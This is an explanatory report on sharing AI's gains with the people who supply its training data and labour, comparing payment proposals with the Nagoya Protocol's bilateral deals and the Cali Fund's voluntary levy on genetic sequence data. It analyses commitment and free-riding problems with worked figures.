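# Sharing the gains from advanced AI with the people who supplied its inputs

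## Who supplies AI's inputs, and why promises to pay them are hard to keep

Benefit-sharing is a duty or promise that whoever profits from a resource gives part of the gain to those who provided it. Governments adopted the idea for the genetic resources of plants, animals and microbes in a 2010 treaty, the Nagoya Protocol. Some oil-producing states practise a version of it by saving drilling revenue in a public fund or paying it out to residents. Since ChatGPT appeared, academics, authors' groups and even a few AI companies have proposed something similar for artificial intelligence.

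An AI model learns patterns from very large collections of text, images, code and recordings. Developers then pay people to label data, rate the model's answers and write examples for it to imitate. AI's input suppliers are the people and communities who provide this material and labor, and most of them hold no stake in the profits.

### What each group gives and receives

Authors and artists supply books, articles, pictures and music, and most have received nothing for their use in training. For *Australian Authors' Sentiment on Generative AI*, Liang, Barrington and colleagues (2025) surveyed 419 members of the Australian Society of Authors in late 2024. Fewer than 1% had received money for AI training through a publisher, and 96% had received none from any other source. Only 13% were certain that a developer had used their work. In a British survey of 13,574 members of the Authors' Licensing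 and Collecting Society, 77% did not know whether their work had been used in training, Publishers Weekly reports. Of the Australians, 79% would refuse permission for their existing work at any price, whereas 81% of the British respondents would welcome a collective licence. Some money has since arrived, notably the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright settlement, about $3,100 a title, as Veltman (2026) reported in *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling*.

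AI companies that buy text and pictures mostly pay whoever controls a large collection. In *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026) compiled 73 publicly reported data deals. Fifteen deals that gave creators no share of revenue came to at least $677.3 million. Six deals mentioned a share for creators, and the only one with a published figure came to $2,500. Because 57 of the 73 deals disclosed no amount, the true totals for both groups are larger. In *The Economics of AI Training Data*, Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025) counted differently and found that seven of 24 major deals paid the original creators. HarperCollins split $5,000 a book equally with its authors, and unionised journalists at Le Monde won 25% of the newspaper's licensing revenue.

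Ordinary internet users have usually received a free service in return for their posts, reviews and answers. People who ran their own websites got credit and visitors. *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use* (Macpherson and Tumadóttir, 2026) describes that bargain as broken now that AI products answer questions without sending anyone to the source. The discussion site Reddit had sold data licences for $203 million by early 2024, but Jia and colleagues note that the volunteers who wrote the posts received none of that money.

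Data workers are the one group that developers routinely pay. Labelling platforms such as Scale AI charge the AI company, keep a fee for coordination and quality control, and pay the annotators. Mercor, a firm that finds specialists to write training material, pays them by the hour and was taking in about $450 million a year when Oderinwale and Kazlauskas wrote. Once paid, these workers have no claim on what the model later earns. Defenders can fairly reply that most wage labour works this way, and that workers who want a share of the gains would have to accept a share of the losses too.

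Patients and whole communities hold records that are valuable mainly when combined. Hanley, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models*, look at general-purpose models trained on brain recordings, many of them from hospitals and publicly funded studies. Researchers typically told participants that they were contributing to science or better care, and participants usually got nothing else in return. The law offers them little more. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), California's highest court refused a patient property rights in tissue that others had turned into a lucrative product. Speakers of a small language have a similar problem, because copyright protects whoever made a recording, not the group whose language is on it. For brain data, Hanley and colleagues doubt that paying individuals is the right answer, since it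 could push poor people to sell what they would rather keep private. They prefer non-monetary benefits, such as cheaper access to the finished tools or shared research infrastructure.

Finally, taxpayers paid for much of the research and many of the open datasets that developers use without charge, including the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of molecular structures. In return, the public gets useful products, jobs and ordinary tax revenue, but no share reserved for it.

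### Paying suppliers and paying citizens

Arguments for sharing AI's profits often merge the claim that developers owe suppliers payment for what they contributed with the claim that everyone should share in AI's gains, regardless of what they contributed.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, defend the universal claim that every person is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who contributed nothing directly to it. Some of their grounds, such as basic human needs and the unfairness of letting birthplace decide a person's prospects, don't depend on contribution, so they apply fully even to a farmer who has never been online.

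Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also make a separate argument from the "global tree of knowledge", the stock of ideas and data that past and present generations built together. They argue that everyone who adds to a joint effort should get something back. The philosopher Robert Nozick objected to arguments of this kind that people who merely happen to benefit from a public good do not owe anything for it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that AI developers do not merely happen to benefit, because they gather public knowledge on an industrial scale and sell what they make from it. A harder objection is that not everyone contributes. Their reply is that nobody can trace who added what, so the best way to repay the debt is to benefit everyone. But if contributions could be measured better, the argument would again call for unequal payments, and the farmer would have to rely on the universal claim.

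Raghavan and Schneier (2023), in *The AI Dividend*, propose charging companies with more than $10 million in annual revenue a fee on their generative AI output and dividing the proceeds equally among all US adults. They justify the payments as compensation for data but would distribute them by citizenship. An American who had never written anything online would receive a full share, while a Kenyan novelist whose books were in the training set would receive nothing. Raghavan and Schneier respond that American data matters most to models used in America and that other countries can pass their own version. In their op-ed, also called *The AI Dividend*, they tell readers that they are "owed profits" for their data and offer Alaska's oil fund as the model. But Alaskans receive oil money as residents of the state, not as suppliers of the oil.

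A scheme's design depends largely on whether it pays people as suppliers or as citizens. To pay suppliers, someone has to establish who contributed and how much, and the money has to cross borders. A single fee might also settle the debt. To pay citizens, a government needs only a tax base and a list of eligible people, and the payment should rise with the gains. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) also notes that tax collected in the country that hosts an AI firm measures what that government can spend, but does not show that the country's own people have the only legitimate claim to the money.

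Compensation for harm also differs from payment for inputs. An author can have a strong claim to payment for a book without having lost any income, and an illustrator can lose her living to a model that was never trained on her drawings. Albanese (2026) reported in *IFRRO Releases New Study on AI, Copyright Issues* that more than 90% of the nearly 2,000 people surveyed by the International Federation of Reproduction Rights Organisations agreed that generative AI had directly cut rightsholders' earnings. Among the Australian authors surveyed two years earlier, 7% were certain that they had lost work to it.

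### Four questions to ask of any scheme

Nobody can enforce payment unless somebody notices the use. Jia and colleagues cite an audit of more than 1,800 datasets in which over 70% omitted licence information, and more than 50% of the licences that did appear contained errors. Similarly, Hanley and colleagues explain that health privacy rules cover the hospital or laboratory that collected a recording, so they stop applying once researchers strip the names and publish it. Even with good records, transaction costs (finding the other party, negotiating, tracking use and enforcing the deal) can exceed what a single blog post or photograph would earn. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) therefore proposes a levy, a fixed percentage of the revenue from selling access to AI models in the European Union, which a company would owe without negotiating each use.

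Elite capture occurs when officials, leaders or intermediaries divert shared money from the people it was meant for. In the AI deals so far, the intermediaries are publishers, record labels and platforms. Rijo (2026) explains in *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues* that under EU copyright rules, a fee for training goes to the rightsholder, who is often not the author. Open Future proposes a levy with a guaranteed share for authors and performers, but does not specify the size of that share.

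*How much is a contribution worth?* *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) compares two ways of dividing a pool of AI revenue between a creator whose data improves the model a lot (quality $q_H$) and one whose data improves it less ($q_L$). If creators as a group receive a share $\alpha$ of revenue $R$, then moving from an equal split to one weighted by quality transfers

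$$\frac{\alpha R\,(q_H - q_L)}{2\,(q_H + q_L)}$$

from the weaker contributor to the stronger. Suppose revenue is $100, creators get 20% of it, and one contributor's data is three times as useful as the other's. An equal split gives each $10; weighting gives $15 and $5. The platform keeps $80 either way. In this model, then, measurement decides how suppliers divide their pool and has no effect on its size, which depends on $\alpha$. Developers often object that pricing every item of data would cost more than the data is worth. RadicalxChange, a nonprofit that the economist Glen Weyl founded, answers that rough estimates by kind of contributor would be enough.

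*Will the promise survive once it becomes expensive?* A promise can have clear beneficiaries and an agreed price and still fail here.

### A promise that costs nothing to make

In social science, a commitment problem is the inability to make a believable threat or promise. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) points out that ordinary commerce would break down without institutions that solve this problem, such as credit cards and consumer protection law, which let strangers trade without trusting each other. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls a commitment credible when others believe that the party making it will follow through. A stricter test also requires a good reason for that belief, usually that the party would be worse off breaking the promise later than keeping it.

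An AI firm with no profit can promise to give away 10% of any profit above some threshold, and the promise costs it nothing that year. It may also bring good press, easier hiring and friendlier regulators. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) describes how everyone would like the benefits of making a commitment without the cost of following through. Suppose the firm's profit above the threshold later reaches $100 billion, so that keeping the promise costs $10 billion. If breaking it costs $2 billion in lawsuits and lost reputation, a firm that counts only its own money will break the promise and end up $8 billion better off.

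*Hidden Commitment Power Is Powerless* (2026) contains a model with the same structure. When payment falls due, the party that made the promise compares what it gets by honouring the contract with what it gets by reneging, and takes the larger. What it gets by reneging depends on the remedies the law imposes, and the size of the promise does not enter into it. Write $s$ for the promised share, $\Pi$ for profit above the threshold and $B$ for the cost of breaking the promise. The firm pays only while

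$$s\,\Pi \le B.$$

With $s$ at 10% and $B$ at $2 billion, the firm pays as long as profit above the threshold is at or below $20 billion. It therefore stops paying in an extraordinarily profitable year, which is when the promise was meant to matter. A firm that promised 20% would stop sooner, once that profit passed $10 billion. At $100 billion, the largest share that a firm with the same $B$ would still pay is 2%.

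Much depends on the assumption that $B$ is fixed, and there are several ways to change it.

Courts can make the penalty grow with the promise. If a judge orders the firm to pay the $10 billion it promised, breaking the promise costs it that amount plus the original $2 billion. But someone must have the right to sue and be likely to win. If the firm expects to lose in court with probability $p$, breaking the promise costs it $2 + 10p$ billion on average, so it pays only when $p$ is at least 80%. Triple damages would lower that threshold to about 27%. A contract with a named beneficiary gives someone grounds to sue, but a pledge on a company blog probably does not.

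Handing over assets early means the firm can't decide later whether to pay. The firm can give an independent trust a special class of shares that pays out 10% of profit above the threshold, while those shares are worth little. To break the promise, it would then have to take back property that belongs to someone else. A cash deposit would not work, because a firm with no profit cannot set aside the $8 billion or more that it would need to forfeit. The firm could still try to get around the trust by issuing new shares, redefining profit or moving the business into a sister company, so the trust needs a veto over such changes.

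An outside party with the power to punish can also raise $B$. A government that could shut the firm out of a market worth more than $8 billion in profit would give it enough reason to keep its promise. But a government that relies on the firm's taxes, or fears that the firm will move abroad, may settle for less, and a firm that expects this will take the threat less seriously.

A firm's reputation might also be worth far more to it than $2 billion, particularly if it needs the same people to supply it again next year. Businesses keep many promises without a court forcing them to, because they expect to deal with the same people again. This protects AI's suppliers less if they can no longer withhold anything.

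### Oil, genetic resources and training data

| | Oil | Genetic resources | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | One field, under a known territory | Living things, often in several countries; sequences in databases | Servers anywhere, in many copies |
| Does use consume it? | Yes | A physical sample, slightly; a sequence, no | No |
| Can the provider cut off supply? | Yes, at the well | Before the sample or sequence leaves, hardly afterwards | Before copying, hardly afterwards |
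| Who holds the legal right? | Usually the state; in the United States, often the landowner | The state, under treaty; in some countries, communities as well | The copyright holder, for creative works; often nobody, for facts, brain recordings or a language |
| How is the price set? | World market, per barrel | Negotiation | Negotiation, deal by deal |

Economists call data nonrival, meaning that one person's use leaves just as much for the next. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas add that owners can restrict access to data but cannot easily stop copying, and that buyers cannot judge a dataset without examining it, which lets them copy it. *Conditional Recall* (2025) describes the same problem for shared information in general: once one side has revealed it, the other cannot credibly promise not to exploit it. By contrast, an oil buyer can test a barrel without acquiring the field.

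A host state's bargaining position tends to improve after an oil company invests, because the company cannot take its wells and pipelines away and the remaining oil is still in the ground. An author, or a community that shares a plant sample, has the most bargaining power before handing over the first copy. A court can order a company to delete a file, but removing one book's influence from a trained model is much harder, and a published gene sequence may already be on thousands of computers.

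Suppliers can still withhold what they have not yet made or published. Jia and colleagues expect the supply of good, varied data to shrink if its creators continue to earn nothing from it. Macpherson and Tumadóttir say this is already happening, as site owners block AI companies' web crawlers and the most valuable material, which is usually human-made, is the most likely to be closed off.

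## Bilateral benefit-sharing under the Nagoya Protocol

Under the Nagoya Protocol, a country can refuse or set terms before a foreign laboratory takes a sample of one of its plants, animals or microbes. This legal right to refuse gives the country bargaining power. The system is bilateral because each deal is between one provider and one user.

For most of the twentieth century, collectors could carry seeds and specimens across borders without owing anything. The Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD), adopted by governments in 1992, changed this by recognising each state's sovereign rights over the genetic resources in its territory. Its three aims are to conserve nature, use it sustainably and share the benefits fairly. It now has 196 Parties (the countries that have ratified it and the European Union), according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27 July* (2026).

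Under the Convention, a country could pass a permit law, but once a sample had left, the country had no reliable way to learn what a laboratory abroad was doing with it. The Nagoya Protocol, which took effect in 2014, is meant to close this gap by also giving duties to the user's country. It applies to research and development on an organism's genetic or biochemical make-up, so it covers searching coffee plants for a gene that resists disease but not shipping coffee beans to a roaster.

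### How a deal works

Suppose a French cosmetics company wants to study a shrub that grows in Cameroon. It first needs prior informed consent, which is permission from a provider who knows what the company plans to do. With this consent, which Cameroon's authority grants for one year, the company can negotiate a contract with whoever provides the plant. The contract, which the Protocol calls mutually agreed terms, sets out fees and royalties, who may patent what, and whether the company may pass the sample on. With both consent and a contract, the company can ask Cameroon for a permit. Other countries arrange this differently. Palau prescribes fourteen items for every contract, and in Malta the contract itself is the permit.

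The company may have picked the shrub because local people use it on burns. If so, the Protocol also calls for the community to consent and to receive a share of the benefits in return for what the treaty calls traditional knowledge.

Cameroon should then publish the permit on the Access and Benefit-sharing Clearing-House, a website that the Convention's Secretariat runs. Publication makes the permit an internationally recognised certificate of compliance, which the company can show as evidence that it obtained the sample lawfully. AI training data rarely comes with a comparable certificate.

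The last step takes place in France. Cameroonian officials have no authority over a laboratory in Lyon, so the Protocol requires each Party to designate at least one checkpoint, an office that collects information from users about where their samples came from and on what terms. Governments have given the job to patent offices, customs posts, research funders and agencies that approve medicines. In the EU, users file one declaration during research and another at the final stage of product development. The checkpoint passes this information to the provider country, usually in a notice called a checkpoint communiqué. Cameroon would learn from it that a product based on its shrub was close to sale, and could check what the contract entitled it to.

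A checkpoint verifies that the user had permission but does not collect royalties. If the company stopped paying, the Cameroonian side would have to sue for breach of contract, possibly in a foreign court.

### What the countries received

The first full set of national reports arrived in 2026. The CBD Secretariat's *Analysis of information from the national reports and other sources* (2026), published in May, draws on 96 of these reports, and on other government filings for the Parties that had not sent one. Many countries ratified the Protocol but did not get past the early stages of implementing it.

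| Stage reached by March 2026 | Number of Parties |
|---|---|
| Ratified the Protocol | 142 |
| Had some law or policy on access and benefit-sharing | 110 |
| Required consent for access | 74 |
| Had issued permits | 64 |
| Had published at least one certificate | 34 |
| Had at least one checkpoint | 65 |
| Had a checkpoint that had received information from users | 33 |
| Had published a checkpoint communiqué | 15 |
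| Had received non-monetary benefits | 59 |
| Had received monetary benefits | 28 |
| Reported an amount of money | 23 |

The 23 countries that gave amounts had received about $53 million since the Protocol took effect. India had received $34.6 million, Costa Rica $5.3 million and South Africa $4.6 million, together 82% of the total according to the CBD Secretariat. Ten of the 23 had received less than $100,000 each. Of the 28 countries that received money, 22 listed access fees or upfront payments and 12 listed royalties, licence fees or payments tied to a project's progress.

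Non-monetary benefits were about twice as common as monetary ones. Fifty-six countries had received research results or other information, 51 had taken part in joint research or publications, and 47 had received training.

The $53 million is an estimate based on inconsistent reports. Some countries gave one figure in their Nagoya report and another in their report on the wider Convention. The reports used different currencies and covered different years. Some included payments for traditional knowledge in their total and others listed them separately, so it is not always clear whether to add the two numbers. The Secretariat averaged the lowest and highest totals that the reports allowed. Its summary is also slightly inconsistent, since the three largest amounts come to 84% of $53 million.

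Filling gaps in the data would also raise the total. South Korea withheld its figures to protect companies' trade secrets. South Africa, whose best-known agreements are with the San and Khoi peoples over hoodia and rooibos, left out money that companies paid directly to the people who harvest plants. Ethiopia reported $71,022 but explained that exchange rates had changed since it signed many of the agreements, so the figure understates their original value. Many countries had no system for tracking payments.

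In July 2026, Van Vooren and Gevrenova, two lawyers at Covington & Burling, reviewed 103 national reports and found that 22 countries had received a total of about $54 million, or about $6.2 million a year. They read largely the same reports as the Secretariat, so the close match with its count is only weak evidence that the reports are right. Their list of large recipients also includes Indonesia, with $2.4 million, and Brazil, with $2.0 million. Brazil's figure covers about 25 years, so part of it must date from before the Protocol existed. The annual total comes to $96,000 for each of the 65 countries they found to have access laws, which may not cover the salaries of the officials who issue the permits.

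### What compliance costs

Van Vooren and Gevrenova estimate that a single large company can spend from several hundred thousand to several million dollars a year on complying with access laws, and that a few spend more than $10 million. The money pays for legal advice, systems that trace samples, and keeping up with more than a hundred national laws. If ten companies spent $1 million each, they would together spend more on compliance in a year than the 22 countries received. The two lawyers conclude that companies are trying to obey the rules, and that complying uses up money that could have gone to conservation.

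They base the estimate on their experience with clients and cite no survey or company accounts. Covington advises pharmaceutical, food and cosmetics companies, the industries that make the payments. Van Vooren also represents industry on the steering committee of the Cali Fund, a UN fund meant to collect payments from companies that use genetic sequence data. These ties are reasons to treat the upper end of the range with caution. But the bottom of the range is about equal to the $280,000 that the average recipient country received each year, so transaction costs would be large relative to the payments even if the estimate were several times too high.

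The spending does not necessarily show good faith, because a company could pay the same lawyers to find out which organisms it can use without owing anything.

Benefit-sharing also costs governments money. Van Vooren and Gevrenova found that the administrator of Brazil's benefit-sharing fund spent at least $315,000 on running it between 2020 and May 2025, which they calculate as 16% of the $2.0 million that Brazil received. This is not a true overhead rate because the two sums cover different periods, and it leaves out the cost of issuing permits and policing users.

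### Why so little was paid

Most permits were unlikely to produce money because they went to non-commercial research, such as a botanist's species survey, which has no revenue to share. Of the 64 Parties that had issued permits, only 17 reported granting them for both commercial and non-commercial purposes.

Commercial projects can take years or decades to reach the market, and many never do. Costa Rica signed agreements with pharmaceutical companies in the 1990s, and told the CBD Secretariat that these had brought no significant benefits. Over the last decade it has turned to cosmetics, plant-based medicines and food supplements, which reach the market sooner, and it now ranks second in the world for money received. This gives some support to the Secretariat's hope that payments will grow as countries gain experience, though Costa Rica's success came partly from switching to different customers.

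The parties also sign their contract before anyone knows what the sample is worth. One Ethiopian agreement provided for $50,000 upfront, $2,000 a year and 3.5% of net profits. Suppose a sample has one chance in a thousand of leading to a product that earns $100 million in net profit. If the product succeeds, the royalty is worth $3.5 million. On the day of signing it is worth

$$\frac{1}{1000} \times 0.035 \times \$100\text{ million} = \$3{,}500,$$

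far less than the upfront fee. The company's own expected profit is only $100,000, so it will not pay much more than $50,000 in advance. Each side can be behaving reasonably, and the provider still ends up with a small sum in nearly every case.

A provider can't avoid this by demanding a high royalty. Peru set the rate for traditional knowledge at 15% of net sales, and users told it that this was too much. A 15% royalty would exceed the entire profit on a product with a 10% profit margin. Peru suspects that the rate is partly why it has had difficulty negotiating agreements. Low royalties become valuable only when a product sells well. By then, the sample has been out of the country for years, and the provider may not know that the product exists.

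Checkpoints should supply that knowledge, but few of them work. Nearly all the Parties in the group that covers Western Europe have one, but 65% of African Parties and 74% of those in Asia and the Pacific do not. By March 2026 governments had published 6,269 certificates but only 371 communiqués. Many samples go to research that never reaches a checkpoint, so the two numbers need not match, but a gap this wide suggests that most providers hear nothing after a sample leaves. A few countries that had received communiqués did not know what to do with them.

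This also makes access harder for the next user. Governments that worry about misuse abroad write stricter access rules and build their own tracking systems, according to the Secretariat's draft findings for talks in Nairobi in August 2026, which the *Statement on behalf of the International Indigenous Forum on Biodiversity* (2026) reproduces. Stricter rules make asking for permission more burdensome, so a company may choose a different plant.

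The United States, one of the largest users of genetic resources, is outside the system. It signed the Convention in 1993 but never ratified it, and only Parties to the Convention can join the Protocol. An American company that collects a plant in Peru must obey Peruvian law while it is there, but no checkpoint in the United States will ask where the plant came from, and Peru will receive no communiqué.

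A company can also work from a published gene sequence without requesting a sample. Governments created the Cali Fund for such cases, but it was "nearly empty" in October 2026, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026).

### Enforcement in Europe and India

EU law requires users to exercise due diligence, which means finding out whether the provider country's rules covered their sample and being able to show that they followed them. Authorities in each member state check compliance. Germany gave the CBD Secretariat an unusually detailed account of its enforcement. Its officials found several users who could not show consent and a contract. They fined two, and the others obtained the documents afterwards. In one case a communiqué prompted the provider country to point out that a user's papers were invalid, and the user applied for proper ones. In other cases the officials asked the provider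 country whether its law applied and got no reply, so they had to drop the proceedings. Britain, which has its own checks now that it is outside the EU, has sent 12 letters of advice.

Worldwide, 78 Parties have rules against using samples taken without permission, and 19 of them have dealt with a violation. The number may be low because nearly all users comply, or because authorities lack information. Half of the Parties that require users to report to a checkpoint had received no information from any user, which makes them unlikely to find violations. There are no good figures on broken contracts either, and the draft findings for Nairobi include a call for more information on the number of disputes.

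India has collected about two-thirds of all the money reported under the Protocol, partly because its benefit-sharing law also binds Indian companies. Divya Pharmacy, an Indian maker of herbal medicines, argued that only foreign companies owed a share, but the High Court of Uttarakhand ruled against it in 2018. Regulators can enforce the law directly against companies in India, with little need for checkpoints in other countries. But domestic enforcement also creates political opposition. In 2023 India's parliament replaced the law's criminal penalties with fines and exempted registered practitioners of traditional medicine.

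India reports that the payments have benefited more than 210 individuals and 10,414 biodiversity management committees, which are local bodies that look after the species in their area. If the committees had split the whole $34.6 million equally, each would have received about $3,300, or roughly $400 a year. The real average must be lower, since some of the money went to individuals. The figures show that the money was spread widely, but not what the committees did with it or whether the people who had looked after a particular plant received any of it.

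Smaller schemes are easier to follow. Bhutan received $35,539 for access to traditional knowledge and paid $29,096 of it directly to the community groups concerned. In Ethiopia, an agreement over a type of sandalwood created more than 130 permanent jobs and paid for an electricity supply that lets Lemat Village pump water around the clock. In Uruguay, by contrast, all the money goes into the environment ministry's fund, which pays for biodiversity projects.

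### Consent, recognition and research capacity

Defenders of the Protocol reply that money is the wrong measure of its success. Many governments told the CBD Secretariat that people undervalue non-monetary benefits, and even Van Vooren and Gevrenova write that the Protocol "was never only about finance". They also credit it with a cultural shift in which countries came to treat genetic resources as part of their national heritage. The power to refuse collectors access is a gain for a government even if it brings in no money.

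Some research benefits have been concrete. Partner institutions taught Malawian scientists to analyse genomes, both in Malawi and abroad, and funded several doctoral students, including the cost of their laptops. Since 2020, researchers have given Costa Rica 99 final project reports and 33 publications. Seventy-three Parties said that the Protocol had helped conservation in their country, though 39 of them said only "to some extent".

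This evidence is weaker than it looks because governments were assessing their own work. Nobody knows how many of the joint papers and shared results would have happened anyway, since scientists often collaborate without a treaty. Most non-monetary benefits also go to universities, research centres and gene banks, not the beneficiaries that the Protocol's phrase "fair and equitable sharing" brings to mind. A village that showed a collector which plant to pick may get a summary of the results. Ethiopia similarly reported that its benefits for traditional knowledge had usually taken the form of feedback, local training and recognition of customary rules.

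The IIFB, which represents indigenous organisations at the biodiversity talks, welcomed the review but was concerned by the "moderate progress" on traditional knowledge and on the provisions for indigenous peoples and local communities. It asked governments to provide more training and to give indigenous peoples a full part in designing the access procedures. The Secretariat's figures support this concern. Seventy-three Parties have measures for sharing the benefits of traditional knowledge with the communities that hold it, but only ten have received any money for such knowledge, and only 3% of the published certificates cover it. Communities have had more success in writing their own rules for outsiders who want access. The Clearing-House now holds 44 sets of these rules, up from three in 2018, most of which came out of aid projects in a few countries.

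The draft decision for the October 2026 meeting of the Protocol's Parties would encourage governments to state in their next reports who received the benefits and how much went to conservation. Few governments included this information in their first reports.

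## The Cali Fund's voluntary levy on users of genetic data

Companies sign Nagoya contracts because they need the plant, but gene sequencing has made the plant itself less necessary. Once a laboratory posts an organism's DNA sequence in a public database, a company anywhere can download it without obtaining the organism or asking permission from the country it came from. Negotiators call such data digital sequence information, or DSI. In 2024 governments created the Cali Fund and invited companies that profit from the data to contribute a small fixed share of their profit or revenue. By October 2026 the fund had collected $7,085.

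### Why contracts fail for sequence databases

American, European and Japanese institutions jointly run the core public archive of genetic sequences, the International Nucleotide Sequence Database Collaboration. It holds 228 million annotated sequences, according to *Multilateral benefit-sharing from digital sequence information will support both science and biodiversity* (Scholz, Freitag and colleagues, 2022). Users download all or part of it 34 million times a year, and about 750 other databases draw on it. The publications linked to it cite 44 sequences on average, so a rule modelled on the Nagoya Protocol could require up to 44 permissions for one article.

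Often nobody would know whom to ask, because only 16% of the sequences came with a country of origin. According to Scholz and colleagues, scientists could and should have named one for 44% of the rest, which would have raised the share to about 53%. Licence records for AI training data have similar gaps.

Pricing a single sequence is also hard, because biologists usually work out what a gene does by comparing it with many others. Most sequences, like single web pages in a training set, are useful mainly as part of a very large collection. Scholz and colleagues go further and say that a sequence has no value in isolation, but their own example of the virus behind Covid-19 suggests otherwise, since laboratories developed tests and vaccines from its published genome within months.

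A country would also gain little by restricting its own data. Companies could switch to sequences from places that impose no conditions, such as the United States or Germany, and scientists in poorer countries, who also depend on the open archive, would find it harder to attract partners. Scholz and colleagues therefore proposed to separate access from payment. Downloads would stay free for everyone, and a shared fund would raise money in another way, such as a small charge on laboratory reagents or a fee on finished products. Some of these researchers work for the institutions that run the archive, so they had a professional interest in keeping it open, but the figures on its scale still support their argument.

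Under this solution, a country that lets everyone download the data has nothing left to withhold from a company that doesn't pay. An author whose book is in a training set is slightly better off, because copyright may let her sue after the book has been copied. A country can claim sovereign rights over its organisms, but it rarely has a comparable claim against a foreign company that downloaded a published sequence.

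### What governments agreed in Montreal and Cali

Third World Network, a policy organisation based in Malaysia, records that governments decided in Montreal in 2022 to set up a global fund for money from genetic sequence data. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2024) contains the terms they agreed at their next conference, in Cali, Colombia. The fund opened in February 2025.

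The decision covers public genetic sequences whose use is not already governed by a contract or another international agreement. Companies that use this data, directly or indirectly, should pay 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue each year. These rates are "indicative" and apply to companies that exceed at least two of three thresholds, averaged over three years: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. The list of industries includes medicines, cosmetics, food supplements, plant and animal breeding, biotechnology, sequencing equipment, and information services, including artificial intelligence. Universities, public research institutes and public databases are not expected to pay.

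The two rates come to the same amount for a company with a 10% profit margin. A company with a higher margin pays less by choosing the revenue rate, and one that made a loss could choose the profit rate and pay nothing. The decision does not specify who chooses the rate. Dwyer (2025), in *Revealed*, used 2024 accounts to calculate that AstraZeneca, Britain's largest drug company, would contribute £41 million at the revenue rate or £66 million at the profit rate. For GSK, the range was £31 million to £35 million.

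A company that pays into the fund receives a certificate for the year. Under the decision, the certificate frees it from any expectation of sharing more money from the sequences the fund covers. But the decision also leaves national laws unchanged, and only invites countries with their own rules on sequence data to align them with the scheme.

The Cali Fund is structured as a levy, but payment is voluntary, although many African and Latin American governments had wanted it to be mandatory. Dwyer reports that the negotiating drafts contained "will" and "shall", and that the final text says "should". Governments were, in effect, stating what companies ought to do, and few companies had made any promises themselves.

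### Three payments in twenty months

TierraViva AI, a British start-up that uses AI to support conservation, made the first payment, of $1,000, nine months after the launch. Its chief executive, Paul Oldham, called it an "ice-breaker" in Carbon Brief's *‘Cali Fund’ aiming to raise billions for nature receives first donation* (2025). The company was too small to meet the thresholds, and Oldham's earlier research had helped negotiators draw up the list of industries, so the payment is weak evidence of other companies' willingness to contribute.

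The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, lists the other two. Prozomix, also British, paid $5,000, and the Belgian company E-BIOM paid $1,085. Two more companies had pledged $3,571 between them. If Prozomix and E-BIOM used the revenue rate, their sales were about $5 million and $1.1 million, far below the $50 million threshold. Probably no company of the size governments had in mind has paid anything. Ginkgo Bioworks, an American biotechnology company and the first to say it intended to contribute, was not among the three.

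The fund's designers mentioned $1 billion a year as a possibility. At that rate, the fund would take in $7,085 in under four minutes. A 2024 analysis for the Convention gave a range of $1 billion to $10 billion. To raise $1 billion at the revenue rate, the companies that pay would need combined sales of $1 trillion, and the world's drug companies alone sell more than that. Raising $10 billion would require sales of $10 trillion, which is hard to reach without counting many industries that use genetic sequences only indirectly.

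Estimates also depend on which profits count. ICF, a consultancy working for the British government, calculated that a compulsory 1% levy on the profits of large British companies that depend on sequence data would raise about £64 million. Dwyer's figures for AstraZeneca and GSK alone add up to more than that, most likely because ICF counted only profits made in Britain and Dwyer counted worldwide profits. A country that legislated alone might be able to tax only the profits made within its borders.

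### One company's reasons not to pay

A company with $10 billion in annual revenue would contribute $10 million at the revenue rate. If a hundred companies of this size all paid, they would supply the hoped-for $1 billion.

We generously assume that each dollar in the fund eventually brings the industry $3, because conservation keeps useful species alive and new laboratories add sequences to the databases. All hundred companies share the benefits equally, whether or not they paid. The table gives our company's annual gain or loss.

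| | The 99 rivals pay | No rival pays |
|---|---|---|
| The company pays | +$20.0 million | −$9.7 million |
| The company does not pay | +$29.7 million | $0 |

If everyone pays, each company is $20 million better off than if nobody does. Yet whatever its rivals do, the company gains $9.7 million by keeping its money. Economists call this free-riding. In general, with $n$ companies, a contribution of $c$ and a return to the industry of $m$ for each dollar, a company that counts only its own money pays if the private value of paying, $V$, satisfies

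$$V \ge c\left(1 - \frac{m}{n}\right).$$

Here $V$ has to reach $9.7 million a year. It could come from good publicity, protection from legal claims, or a reward or penalty from a government. Siva Thambisetty, a law professor at the London School of Economics, told Dwyer that the first contribution was a "prize that's just waiting to be won", because investors would notice a company that led the way. British officials made the same case to AstraZeneca before the launch, offering it a place among the "frontrunners", but the company declined the meeting. GSK said that nobody was available to attend. Neither company seems to have thought the publicity was worth tens of millions of pounds.

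Companies often describe this as a competition problem. Juliette Landry of IDDRI, a think tank in Paris, told AFP that a company may well ask why it should contribute when its competitors do not. The disadvantage is small, because a tenth of a percent of revenue is ten cents on a $100 product, and few customers would leave over that. But a company may prefer to keep $10 million regardless of competition, and in the table it would keep the money even if all its competitors paid.

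### What the companies say

Companies' first worry is paying twice. A country whose national law covers sequence data could still charge a drug maker that holds a Cali certificate, because the decision left such laws in place. AFP reports that companies want national authorities to accept the certificates. The complaint is reasonable, and it is up to governments to fix the problem. But companies risk paying twice only to the extent that countries actually charge for sequence data, and that risk doesn't explain why nobody paid even a reduced amount.

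Companies also want to know where the money goes. Vishaish Uppal, a director at the conservation group WWF-India, said their main concern was safeguards on spending. The UN office that administers the fund has long experience with trust funds, but governments had not settled how to divide the money among countries, so companies could not know who would receive their contributions. Part of the difficulty is that the fund can't build a record of good spending until someone contributes.

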